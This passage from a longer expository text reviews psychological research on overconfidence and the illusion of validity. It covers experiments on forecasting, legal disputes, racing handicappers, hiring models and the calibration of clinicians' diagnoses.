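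Tversky and Griffin also looked for underconfidence outside such puzzles. They discreetly asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, the colleagues were 66% sure they would take the job they thought more likely, but 23 of the 24 took it. A small advantage is evidence of low strength, but someone who knows both jobs well will nearly always act on it. Tversky and Griffin acknowledged that people may also enjoy feeling free to choose, or may not want to seem too sure.

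They therefore compared predictions by two groups of students. One group of 111 gave probabilities for 12 events in the next two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would avoid losing either of their next two games. Their average confidence was 77%, and they were right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted how they would answer a survey of their opinions later in the term. They were 81% confident, and 87% of their predictions came true. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2002) notes that overconfidence also disappears on very easy questions, where people are often underconfident.

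This explanation is hard to test outside coin puzzles because nobody can measure strength and weight separately. A researcher who finds overconfidence can always say afterwards that the evidence must have had more strength than weight. Tversky and Griffin tried to answer this objection with a game in which each player could cooperate with a partner or exploit him. The players interviewed each other for five minutes and then predicted their own moves and their partners'. They were 84% confident about themselves and 83% about their partners, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and only 68% about their partners. They barely took into account that they had known their partners for five minutes and themselves all their lives. However, unlike the students who had predicted their own survey answers, the players were not underconfident about themselves.

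### Added detail

Detail can make a prediction more convincing while making it less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* by questioning 115 professional forecasters at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

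An invasion and a suspension of diplomatic relations cannot be more probable together than the suspension alone, because whenever both happen, the suspension happens. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the combination more probable the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the suspension a cause, so the two events form a story that is easy to believe. But every extra event is another way for the prediction to fail. A story with five steps, each of which is 80% likely if the earlier ones happen, has only a 33% chance of coming true in full.

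No forecaster in this experiment contradicted himself, since each gave only one of the two estimates. The first group may not have thought of an invasion, in which case their estimate was too low and the added detail helped the second group by reminding them of a real possibility. Even so, the second group should have considered other causes too. The estimates were also very low, so the experiment shows that detail raises the probability people assign to an event, but not that it makes them certain.

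### One side of a dispute

A story may also seem coherent because the listener has heard only part of the evidence. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people allow for this when they know they have heard only part. They gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes. Some students read arguments from both sides. The others read only the background, or the background and one side's arguments. All were asked to guess how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides favoured the plaintiff, and to give a range that was 90% likely to contain the right number.

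Students who read one side knew that the jurors had read both, and they could easily have imagined the other side's arguments. The arguments contained no new facts, and someone who reads that a father can offer a child more money can guess, for example, that the mother will mention the time she can spend with the child.

| What the students read | Average guess (jurors out of 20) | Average width of range | Average error (jurors) |
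|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

The students' guesses leaned toward the side they had read, especially when both sides had strong arguments. Students who read only one side also gave narrower ranges than those who read both, which suggests that they were more confident. Their accuracy did not justify the extra confidence. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate than those who read both sides, and students who read only the defendant's arguments were about as accurate as those who read both.

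The difference in confidence was small, however. The ranges of students who read one side were less than one juror narrower on average, and everyone's ranges covered about half of the possible answers, so the students were far from certain. The experiment is better evidence that people fail to correct for missing arguments than that one-sided evidence makes them extremely confident. Brenner and colleagues also greatly reduced the bias simply by asking people to judge how strong the other side's case was compared with the one they had read.

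In four experiments, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that people who heard a weak case for one side of a dispute often became more confident that the other side was right. These listeners may have compared the case with what they expected a good one to contain. If they had only counted the points in favour of each side, even a weak case would have helped its own side a little.

People can also produce one-sided evidence for themselves. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people assessing an answer they have chosen try to justify it, so they concentrate on evidence for it and disregard evidence against it. Another experiment in Tversky and Griffin's draft shows a related failure. They told 50 students that a coin was one of two types and asked which it was. One type came up heads 60% of the time. The other came up heads 50% of the time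 for some judgments and 25% for others. After seven heads in twelve spins, the correct probability that the coin is the first type is 54% if the alternative is 50% heads and 95% if the alternative is 25% heads. The students' median answers were 55% and 65%. They had noticed that seven heads in twelve is about what a 60% coin produces, but largely neglected how poorly it fits a 25% coin.

This result also requires a change to Kahneman and Tversky's original account, which proposed that confidence depends on how much better the chosen outcome fits the evidence than the other outcomes do. In Tversky and Griffin's experiment, people mostly judged how well the chosen outcome fitted and paid much less attention to the others.

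### Fluency

People may also believe something because it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease fluency. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino tested whether repetition, which makes a statement easier to process, also makes it more believable. They gave students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each statement was true. One statement was that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed the same.

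Other researchers have replicated this result. Warnings don't remove the effect. In a 1979 experiment, participants still rated repeated statements as truer after the experimenters told them that repetition was no sign of truth. Knowledge doesn't fully protect people either. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to believe that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, even when they could name the kilt when asked directly. Like the illusion of validity, the effect can persist despite information that should correct it. But in the original experiment it was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it concerned trivia, not predictions.

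Some other effects of fluency have replicated less well. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more trick maths problems when the text was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them less confident of their first answer and led them to think again. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that hard-to-read text did not help people solve the problems. Ease may still increase confidence, but the 2007 result was probably a fluke.

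How easily people find arguments can even affect their confidence more than how many they have. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes an experiment in which people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who had to list only one. A fourth reason is usually harder to find than the first, and people probably took this difficulty as a sign that their answer was weak.

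### The self-consistency model

Koriat developed a rival explanation of confidence after finding in his own research in the 1970s that people's confidence helped predict their accuracy even when they were judging words in languages they did not know. He had shown them pairs of opposites from these languages, such as "tuun" and "luk", and asked them to match the words with English ones, such as "deep" and "shallow". They were right 53.6% of the time when they called an answer a wild guess, and 65.9% of the time when they thought they were reasonably likely to be right.

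Koriat suspected that confidence rose with an answer's popularity rather than its correctness. That experiment could not separate the two, because the most popular answer was usually correct. He therefore ran another with many pairs that most people were likely to match wrongly. On these pairs, people were more confident when they gave the popular wrong answer than when they gave the correct one.

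To explain this, Koriat supposes that someone facing a question with two possible answers brings to mind a small sample of considerations, which may be facts, associations or hunches. Each supports one answer. The person chooses the answer that most of them support, and is more confident the more the considerations agree. People with similar experiences draw on roughly the same pool of considerations, so they tend to choose the same answers and feel sure about the same ones.

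Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer X and that each person samples seven. About 87% of people will choose X. A third of people will find six or seven considerations in favour of X and feel very sure of it. Only 0.4% will find six or seven in favour of the other answer, Y, so people who choose Y will usually do so by a narrow margin and feel less sure. These percentages are the same whichever answer is correct. Koriat's choice of seven considerations was a guess. People in one of his studies could list only about three reasons per question, and he assumed that they had others they couldn't put into words.

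He tested these ideas with 41 people and 105 general-knowledge questions, many of which he had chosen because they mislead people. Average confidence was 70.9% for majority answers and 64.6% for minority answers. The difference remained when he adjusted for how confident each person generally was, so it did not arise simply because confident people favoured popular answers. Within each person, confidence and accuracy had an average correlation of +.47 on questions that most people answered correctly, but −.24 on questions that most people answered wrongly. On the second group of questions, people were therefore more confident when they were wrong.

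Suppose someone is asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. If most of what she remembers about Australia involves Sydney, she will probably choose Sydney and feel sure of it. Someone who chooses Canberra after some hesitation will be correct but less confident.

If Koriat is right, people who report their confidence are estimating whether they would give the same answer again. When his participants answered the questions a second time, they repeated 95% of the answers they had been more confident about and 74% of the others. On 36 questions that he selected from the set, people's confidence was 12.4 percentage points higher than their accuracy, but only 6.8 points higher than the share of other participants who agreed with them, and 12.8 points lower than the rate at which they repeated their answers. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily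 on which questions a researcher selects, a matter psychologists have long disputed, but all three comparisons use the same questions.

Both explanations can account for the correlated aptitude tests. Kahneman and Tversky would say that two matching scores make one grade look like an especially good match, and Koriat would say that the considerations agree. The coin experiment also fits Koriat's model if each spin counts as one consideration, because confidence then depends on the share of heads, not the number of spins. But Koriat found that confidence also rises with the amount of information that comes to mind, whichever answer it supports, so people are not completely insensitive to quantity. Harvey concluded in 1997 that no single theory adequately explained the many influences on confidence. Koriat's later model also leaves some unexplained, such as why people neglect the alternative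 hypothesis when they judge a coin.

The main disagreement is about how often confidence misleads. Kahneman and Tversky stressed that consistent and extreme evidence makes people confident and often makes them less accurate. Koriat thinks that agreement among considerations usually indicates accuracy, because most of what people have learned about the world is true. He expects confidence to mislead people when the considerations they share favor the wrong answer. His evidence comes mostly from questions with two possible answers, for which researchers could check what most people believed. When experts forecast something new, nobody knows in advance whether their shared considerations are misleading. If they are, experts with the same training will tend to make the same mistake, and each will feel surer because the considerations agree. A client who consults several of them will find that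 they agree with one another, but their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

Koriat's model also suggests why people can remain confident in individual predictions even when they know such predictions often fail. Tversky and Griffin note that overconfidence shrinks greatly or disappears when people estimate how many of their answers were right overall, instead of rating how sure they are of each one. Koriat suggests that people may rely on agreement among considerations only when they judge a single answer. To estimate their overall success, they have to think about how well they usually do. An officer assessor could therefore admit that his forecasts were little better than guesses and still feel certain about a particular candidate, because everything he had noticed about that candidate supported the same forecast.

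## Why information and experience can raise confidence without raising accuracy

An officer assessor who watched a candidate for a second hour would have learned more about him. If most of what he learned had fitted his existing opinion, he would have become more confident, whether or not his forecast had become more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment that tested whether people judge someone more accurately when they learn more about him.

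### A case history in four parts

Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes how Oskamp recruited 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates to read a four-part case history of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man who had been a maladjusted adolescent. The first part introduced Kidd as a war veteran who worked as a business assistant in a floral decorating studio. The other parts covered his childhood up to age 12, his school and college years, and his army service and later life.

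After each part, the judges answered the same 25 questions and said how likely each answer was to be right. Oskamp had written the questions from facts about Kidd's life, but the judges had to infer the answers from their general impression of him. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right.

| After reading | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 26% | 33% |
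| Part 2 | 23% | 39% |
| Part 3 | 28% | 46% |
| Part 4 | 28% | 53% |

By the end, the average judge expected to have about 13 answers right but had 7, and more than 90% of the judges were overconfident. The small changes in accuracy could easily have been due to chance. The judges changed fewer answers after each new part, as we would expect if they had made up their minds early.

The experiment used only one case and 25 questions. If the later parts of Kidd's story contained little relevant to those questions, they could not have helped anyone answer them, and another case might have given a different result. But even then, the judges had no reason to become more confident. A more serious problem is that some of the extra confidence may have come from answering the same questions four times rather than from the reading. Oskamp found no significant differences between the psychologists and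 the students, but with only eight psychologists, he could have missed any difference that was not large.

### Racehorses and football teams

In a study presented in 1973, another psychologist, Paul Slovic, found the same pattern among experienced racing handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. Each of eight handicappers chose the information he considered most useful, then predicted the winners of 40 races four times, once each with his top 5, 10, 20 and 40 items. Each race had ten horses, so a guesser would pick the winner 10% of the time (Collins, *Additional information*).

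With five items of information, the handicappers picked 17% of the winners and expected to pick 19%, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. With ten items, they still picked 17% but expected to pick 24%. With 40 items, they still picked 17% but expected to pick more than 30%. As they received more information, three of the eight became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight became more confident.

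Each handicapper had ranked the items himself and saw his top five first, which helps explain why the rest added so little. But because he had done the ranking, he had good reason to expect this.

Across three further studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008), confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one of the studies, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), people who knew college football well predicted the results of games. This is a weaker claim than Slovic's result would support, since information can improve people's predictions and still leave them more overconfident.

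An extra fact can even make predictions worse. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge*, a 2007 paper on predicting basketball games, fans earned less real money if they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names had helped. The vivid names may have distracted them from more useful statistics, just as interviews may have distracted the interviewers who did better without them.

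### Where the extra confidence comes from

Much of what a judge learns later repeats what she already knows. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in a review of research on judgment, describe a study of expert livestock judges. The experts could use all the information when they received eleven uncorrelated facts about a sow, but when they saw photographs of real sows, a few features were enough to account for their judgments. The features of a real animal tend to go together, as the scores on the correlated aptitude tests did, so the rest add little information.

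Facts about a racehorse can overlap in the same way. Suppose each item has a validity of .30 and any two items correlate at .40. If the handicapper combines them perfectly, five items have a validity of .42 and 40 items have only .47. Tsai and colleagues suggest that judges don't allow for their own limited ability to use more information, so a real handicapper may not get even this small improvement.

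People can also interpret new information so that it supports what they already believe. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, give the example of stock market analysts. If the market rises after good economic news, the analysts say it is responding to the news, and if it falls, they say investors had already allowed for the news. One of the two psychologists had taken a broker's course in reading price charts, where the instructor had taught 83 signs after 8 sessions and still had many more to teach.

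When a forecaster has many signs to choose from, some will fit the past by luck. Suppose a bettor studies four past contests between two teams, looking for a sign that picked every winner. If he has five unrelated and worthless signs, there is a 28% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. If he has 40, the chance is 92%. The extra information makes it easier to find a convincing rule, but the rule will still pick only about half of future winners.

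### Learning from labelled examples

Fischhoff and Slovic predicted that studying labeled examples would make people more confident but no more accurate. In their first experiment, people spent five minutes looking at ten handwritten copies of a Latin sentence, five by Americans and five by Europeans. Only some saw labels giving the writer's continent. Everyone then classified ten new specimens and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Fischhoff and Slovic had chosen specimens that other students could identify only about half the time, and they thought the task was impossible.

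In other experiments, people diagnosed invented ulcer cases as malignant or benign, predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, tried to pick the winner from three racehorses, and judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Guessing would be right a third of the time for the horses and half the time for the other tasks.

| Task | Accuracy with labels | Confidence with labels | Accuracy without labels | Confidence without labels |
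|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77% | 75% | 53% | 65% |
| Ulcers | 76% | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Stocks | 49% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| Horse races | 42% | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| Children's drawings | 54% | 67% | 52% | 68% |

The prediction failed. In the handwriting and ulcer tasks, people learned a surprising amount from the labelled examples, and their extra confidence was justified. In a later experiment, people who saw just one labelled example of each kind reached 63% accuracy for handwriting and 71% for ulcers. In the other three tasks, people learned almost nothing from the labels, but they didn't become more confident either.

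People were overconfident about stocks, horses and drawings whether or not they had seen any labels. Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that finding patterns in past cases can make people overconfident but isn't necessary for it. People who understand a task can usually think of a rule for doing it, and Fischhoff and Slovic suggested that thinking of one may be enough to make them believe in it. For example, someone judging the ulcer cases might think that "rugal pattern", one of the signs, sounds malignant.

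Fischhoff and Slovic warned 76 people that it might well be impossible to tell the drawings apart, and told them they could answer 50% every time if they were totally uncertain. Average confidence fell by only about five percentage points, and just six people answered 50% every time.

### What an employer can see

The people who learned to recognise handwriting saw equal numbers of both kinds, correctly labelled, within five minutes. Someone who selects job applicants never gets training like this. *Confidence in Judgment: Persistence of the Illusion of Validity* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) models what she learns instead.

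Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 60 of them could do it well, and an employer accepts 30. Her judgment has no validity, so the people she accepts are no better than those she rejects.

| | Able to succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Rejected | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| All applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The employer sees 18 successes and 12 failures, but not the 42 rejected applicants who would have succeeded, so she knows about only 12 of her 54 mistakes. If she believes that few people can do the job, a success rate of 60% will seem to prove that she is good at choosing. She would have done as well by choosing at random, but to discover this she needs to know that 60% of all the applicants could have succeeded, which she can't learn from the people she hired. With an easier job that 90 of the applicants could do, she would see 27 successes out of 30 and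 have even more reason to feel pleased.

The employer may judge herself by her number of successes rather than her success rate. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered how many times something had happened, rather than the proportion of possible occasions on which it had happened. If the employer repeats this selection every year for ten years, she will have 180 successes to remember. Her success rate will still be 60%, but if she counts successes, experience will make her more confident.

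Now suppose accepting people makes them more likely to succeed, perhaps because the company trains them well, and 75% of those she accepts succeed. She will see 22 or 23 successes out of 30. If acceptance had no such effect, an employer choosing 30 of these applicants would need a validity of about .34 to get the same result, assuming bell curves. That is about the validity of an assessment centre, so the company's training has made her look skilled even though her judgments are worthless.

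Following up the rejected applicants would not correct her mistake. If 60% of them succeeded in similar jobs elsewhere, her own choices would still have done better by 15 percentage points. She could easily credit her judgment for that difference when it came entirely from how the company treated the people it hired. To separate the effect of her judgment from the effect of that treatment, she would have to accept some applicants at random and give them the same training as the people she chose.

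Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment, and stay that way, under a wide range of conditions. Their result comes from a model, so it shows how employers could acquire unjustified confidence but doesn't measure how many have. Missing feedback also doesn't explain every case, since Kahneman and his fellow assessors remained confident despite regular reports that their forecasts were poor.

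### Predictions that affect the outcome

Someone can see the outcome of every judgment they make and still draw the wrong conclusion. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service.

Suppose 70% of customers tip generously after good service and 40% after poor service, whoever they are. A waiter serves 100 customers, expects half of them to be generous, and gives good service only to that half. Of the 50 he serves well, 35 tip generously, and of the 50 he serves poorly, 30 do not. His predictions are right 65 times out of 100, although he knows nothing about his customers.

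The waiter could test himself by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip generously and good service to some he doesn't. If he treated half of each group well, he would find that 55% of each group tipped generously. But if he really can spot generous customers, the test will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this problem would always choose to run the test.

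Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and the owner strengthens it, the bridge stays up and neither of them finds out whether the warning was correct. The owner may decide that the engineer worries too much, and the engineer may feel that he saved the bridge.

### Late and ambiguous feedback

Fischhoff and Slovic point out that most feedback outside the laboratory arrives late, when people no longer remember exactly what they predicted or why. Cases are often so far apart that people cannot see a pattern in their mistakes. When the outcome is ambiguous, they can explain a mistake away.

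Knowing an outcome also distorts people's memory of what they expected. In experiments in the 1970s, Fischhoff told people how historical events had turned out, and they overestimated how likely they would have been to predict them. An employer who dismisses someone after a year may feel that she had doubts about him from the start. If she didn't write down her prediction, she will find it hard to learn from having been wrong.

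People examine their failures more critically than their successes. In 1983 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported that people who had bet on football games tended to accept their wins at face value and explain away their losses. A bettor who loses because of a fumble in the last minute can tell himself that he chose the better team and nearly won. That may be true, but unless he also counts the bets he nearly lost, his record will look better to him than it is.

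Clear feedback does not always help. Sieck (2005) describes experiments in which people made judgments with the help of a statistical equation. Telling them the outcomes did not reduce their overconfidence, and neither did telling them how well their confidence matched their accuracy. An enhanced version of the second kind of feedback did reduce it, and also led people to rely more on the equation, which improved their judgments.

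### When information and practice improve accuracy

Additional information and experience often do improve predictions. The handwriting and ulcer experiments show that a few minutes of practice can be enough to help when the cases contain a real pattern and the labels are correct. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* found that people who were more willing to consider evidence against their views collected more information before making an estimate, and that people who collected more information made better estimates.

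Extra information doesn't always make people more overconfident. In a 1986 experiment, people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained some quantity. When they had more information, their predictions were more accurate and their ranges wider, so they became less overconfident. People with little information gave more extreme estimates and seemed more certain of them. In a multi-year forecasting tournament on world politics, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate as new information arrived, and the forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points.

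As a political event approached, the tournament forecasters could learn things that nobody could have known earlier. Slovic's handicappers lacked this advantage, because the details they were given came from records that already existed when they made their first prediction. A new poll is a better reason to become surer about an election than another profile of the candidate.

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* compared people of different ages. Age is only a rough measure of experience, since someone of 60 may have had no practice at the task. The study found little sign that older people were worse at estimating their own performance or comparing it with other people's. But older people tended to be more certain that they knew the right answer when they stated probabilities, though not when they gave ranges.

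Few studies have tested how extra information affects professionals. Oskamp's study included eight psychologists, and Slovic's included eight handicappers. The best later evidence comes from Kausel and colleagues (2016), who ran two studies with people responsible for hiring. One group predicted candidates' job performance from standardised test scores alone, and another also received information from an unstructured interview. The second group was more overconfident. This supports Oskamp's finding in a task familiar to the participants from their work, but only for unstructured interviews, which are notoriously weak predictors of performance. An employer given the results of a second good test instead might have become more confident with good reason.

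## Confidence and accuracy among clinicians

Oskamp's clinical psychologists judged a single patient. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, in which 1,485 clinicians made judgments about mental health or personality and rated their confidence. The judgments included diagnoses and predictions, such as whether a patient would become violent or a treatment would fail. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was .15 (confidence interval .06 to .24).

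Clinicians were therefore somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident. Miller and colleagues concluded that confidence was "better calibrated" than scholars had assumed, but a correlation measures discrimination, not calibration, so it can't be used to determine how overconfident the clinicians were.

### What a correlation of .15 means for one patient

Suppose a clinician diagnoses 200 patients and gets 140 (70%) right. She feels sure about half of her diagnoses and unsure about the other half. If her confidence correlates .15 with her accuracy, she will be right about 77 of the 100 patients she feels sure about and 63 of the 100 she doesn't.

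A patient who learns that his doctor is sure of her diagnosis should raise his estimate that it is correct from 70% to 77%. Her confidence is useful to know, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to get a second opinion, because if only the patients she was unsure about got one, 23 of her 60 mistakes would go unchecked. At the bottom of the confidence interval, she would correctly diagnose 73% of the patients she was sure about and 67% of the others, compared with 81% and 59% at the top.

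About half of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so confidence is a better guide to accuracy in some situations than in others. Miller and colleagues found that confidence was more closely related to accuracy when the problem was common and when clinicians worked from written materials. The relationship was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did when they answered the same questions four times. It was also stronger in older studies than in newer ones.

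Publication bias seems to have lowered the average, because small studies were more likely to be published if they found a weak or negative relationship between confidence and accuracy. The true average may therefore be a little higher than .15. Researchers usually worry about the opposite bias, in which journals publish only impressive results.

### Easy and hard cases

Psychologists often have no test that can settle whether a diagnosis was right, but doctors in general medicine often do, so researchers can write up cases with known answers. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues published an experiment in which 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four such cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians saw each case in stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and finally a definitive test. At each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and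 rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

From the easier cases to the harder ones, the physicians' accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, but their confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. If we read a confidence rating of 6.4 as 64%, they were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the harder cases and by 17 on the easier ones. These gaps are rough because the physicians weren't asked to give probabilities.

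Before the physicians saw the definitive test results, Meyer and colleagues asked them what further help they would want. The more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. On the harder cases, physicians asked for more reference materials but not more second opinions or referrals, according to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*. A physician who is wrongly confident is therefore less likely to order the test that would reveal the mistake.

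Hardeep Singh, one of Meyer's co-authors, argued in the CRICO interview *Bold and Wrong* that the physicians' certainty on these cases "should have been really low". But a case that almost everyone gets wrong may not look difficult. If the symptoms closely resemble those of a more common disease, most physicians will think of that disease and feel fairly sure of it, as Koriat's model predicts for misleading questions. They are still overconfident, but they may have had no reason within the case itself to doubt their diagnosis.

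The two hard cases also made up half of the experiment, surely a larger share than in ordinary practice. In *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, Berner and Graber accept that most diagnoses are correct but argue that physicians underestimate how often their own are wrong. Meyer's experiment supports that argument, but it doesn't measure how overconfident physicians are across a normal week's patients.

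### Students, residents and faculty

If experience made doctors overconfident, senior doctors would be the most overconfident. In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Friedman, Gatti and colleagues tested 72 final-year medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Each person diagnosed nine difficult cases from a set of 36. A response counted as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the person's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers measured confidence by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help with the diagnosis.

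When confidence and correctness didn't match, residents were overconfident 41% of the time, faculty 36% and students 25%. In the other mismatches, which were the majority in all three groups, people had listed the right diagnosis but doubted themselves.

*You think the diagnosis is correct*, in Today's Hospitalist, gives the share of cases in which confidence and correctness matched (64% for faculty, 63% for residents and 78% for students) and how often each group was right. The match percentages make the students look wiser than they were. Using both sets of figures, we can estimate how often each group was right when it felt confident. The faculty's confidence and correctness didn't match in 36% of cases. They were overconfident in about a third of those, or 13% of all cases, and underconfident in the other 23%. They were right in 50% of cases, including the 23% in which they were underconfident,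 so they were both confident and right in 27%. They therefore felt confident in 40% of cases and were right in about two-thirds of those.

| Group | Listed the correct diagnosis | Felt confident | Right when confident | Right when not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26% | 15% | 63% | 19% |
| Residents | 44% | 37% | 59% | 35% |
| Faculty | 50% | 40% | 68% | 38% |

The students were rarely overconfident, mainly because they knew they were often guessing and so rarely felt confident. When they did feel confident, they were wrong roughly as often as the doctors.

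All three groups were much more accurate when they felt confident, which suggests that confidence was more informative here than in the average study of mental health. But the size of the difference depends on the cutoff between confident and unconfident. The relationship was weaker in another analysis of the same experiment, which correlated confidence ratings with correctness. The correlation was about .11 overall and was not significant among the residents.

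Willingness to seek help is also an imperfect measure of confidence. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026) describes physicians who were very unsure of the final diagnosis but remained confident in their approach to finding it. Such a doctor may see no need for help even though she doubts her diagnosis. If a patient asks whether she is confident, she could truthfully say yes, and the patient would learn nothing about whether the diagnosis is right.

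Later research on experience is mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared confidence with accuracy. Confidence was often a poor guide to accuracy at every level of experience, and some studies found underconfidence, particularly among trainees. But experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of ear disease, the most experienced group was both the most accurate and the most confident.

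Aiyer and colleagues also describe experiments in which clinicians became more confident after receiving extra patient information with no diagnostic value. Asking clinicians to consider specific alternatives improved their accuracy and calibration, but asking them to reflect on their decision without further guidance did not seem to help. Most of the 77 studies used written cases, and it is unclear how well these represent a hospital ward. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate in a realistic simulation than on paper, but also less confident.

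### After a positive test

Doctors can also be too sure that a patient has a disease because they trust a test too much. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 practitioners about common situations in primary care. For a healthy 45-year-old woman with no risk factors and a positive mammogram, the typical estimate of her chance of having breast cancer was 50%, but the correct answer was below 10%, according to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*. For a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray, practitioners put the chance of pneumonia at 95%, but it was at most 65%.

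A low base rate can make most positive results false, even when the test is fairly good. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and that mammograms detect 4 of the 5 but also give false positives for 80 of the healthy women. Of the 84 women with positive results, only 4, or about 5%, have cancer. A doctor who judges only by how well a positive result fits cancer will overlook how few of these women have it.

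These practitioners gave probabilities for a described patient, so the survey measured their calibration, not whether they were more confident when they were right. A doctor might also act sensibly on a badly inflated estimate, because a 5% chance of cancer is enough to justify a further test, which would usually correct the mistake.

### Diagnosis and prognosis

*Conditions for intuitive expertise* describes medicine as a fairly high-validity environment, and gives the example of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and identified a range of signs of infection, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick infants, and the blood tests soon showed whether they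 had been right.

Long-range prognosis offers much less opportunity to learn. Kahneman and Klein note that psychotherapists, for example, may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman thinks this helps explain the illusion of validity, because professionals with real skill at one task become confident about another. A doctor who is good at recognising a disease may feel just as sure about how the patient will be in five years.

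Suppose a cancer specialist tells 50 patients that they each have an 80% chance of surviving for five years, when the true chance is 70%. She expects 40 to survive, but about 35 will. Even if the true chance had been 80%, there would have been a 6% chance of 35 or fewer survivors. So after following every patient for five years, she would have only modest evidence that she had been too optimistic.

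Doctors can change the outcomes they predict, like the waiter who gave better service to customers he expected to tip well. An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease.

Doctors don't always find out whether a diagnosis was right. A doctor in an emergency department may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. Aiyer and colleagues warn that clinicians who hear nothing may carry on as if they had been right. The distinction between diagnosis and prognosis matters because of the feedback that usually follows a diagnosis, and a doctor learns no more from a diagnosis that nobody checks than from a five-year forecast. Miller's average of .15 pools diagnoses with predictions, so it doesn't show how much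 less reliable a clinician's confidence is when she looks further ahead.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by clinicians and other experts with predictions by simple statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later review of 136 studies found the rules more accurate in 63, the clinicians in 8, and no difference in 65. These comparisons didn't measure how sure the clinicians felt, and the rules were often wrong too. But they show that a clinician has little reason to trust her prediction over a rule's just because she feels she understands the patient in a way no formula could. People also often reach different conclusions when they judge the same case twice. A clinician who would make a different prediction from the same file next month has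 no good reason to feel certain of today's. Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing officer candidates, and it helped him make sense of his own failures.

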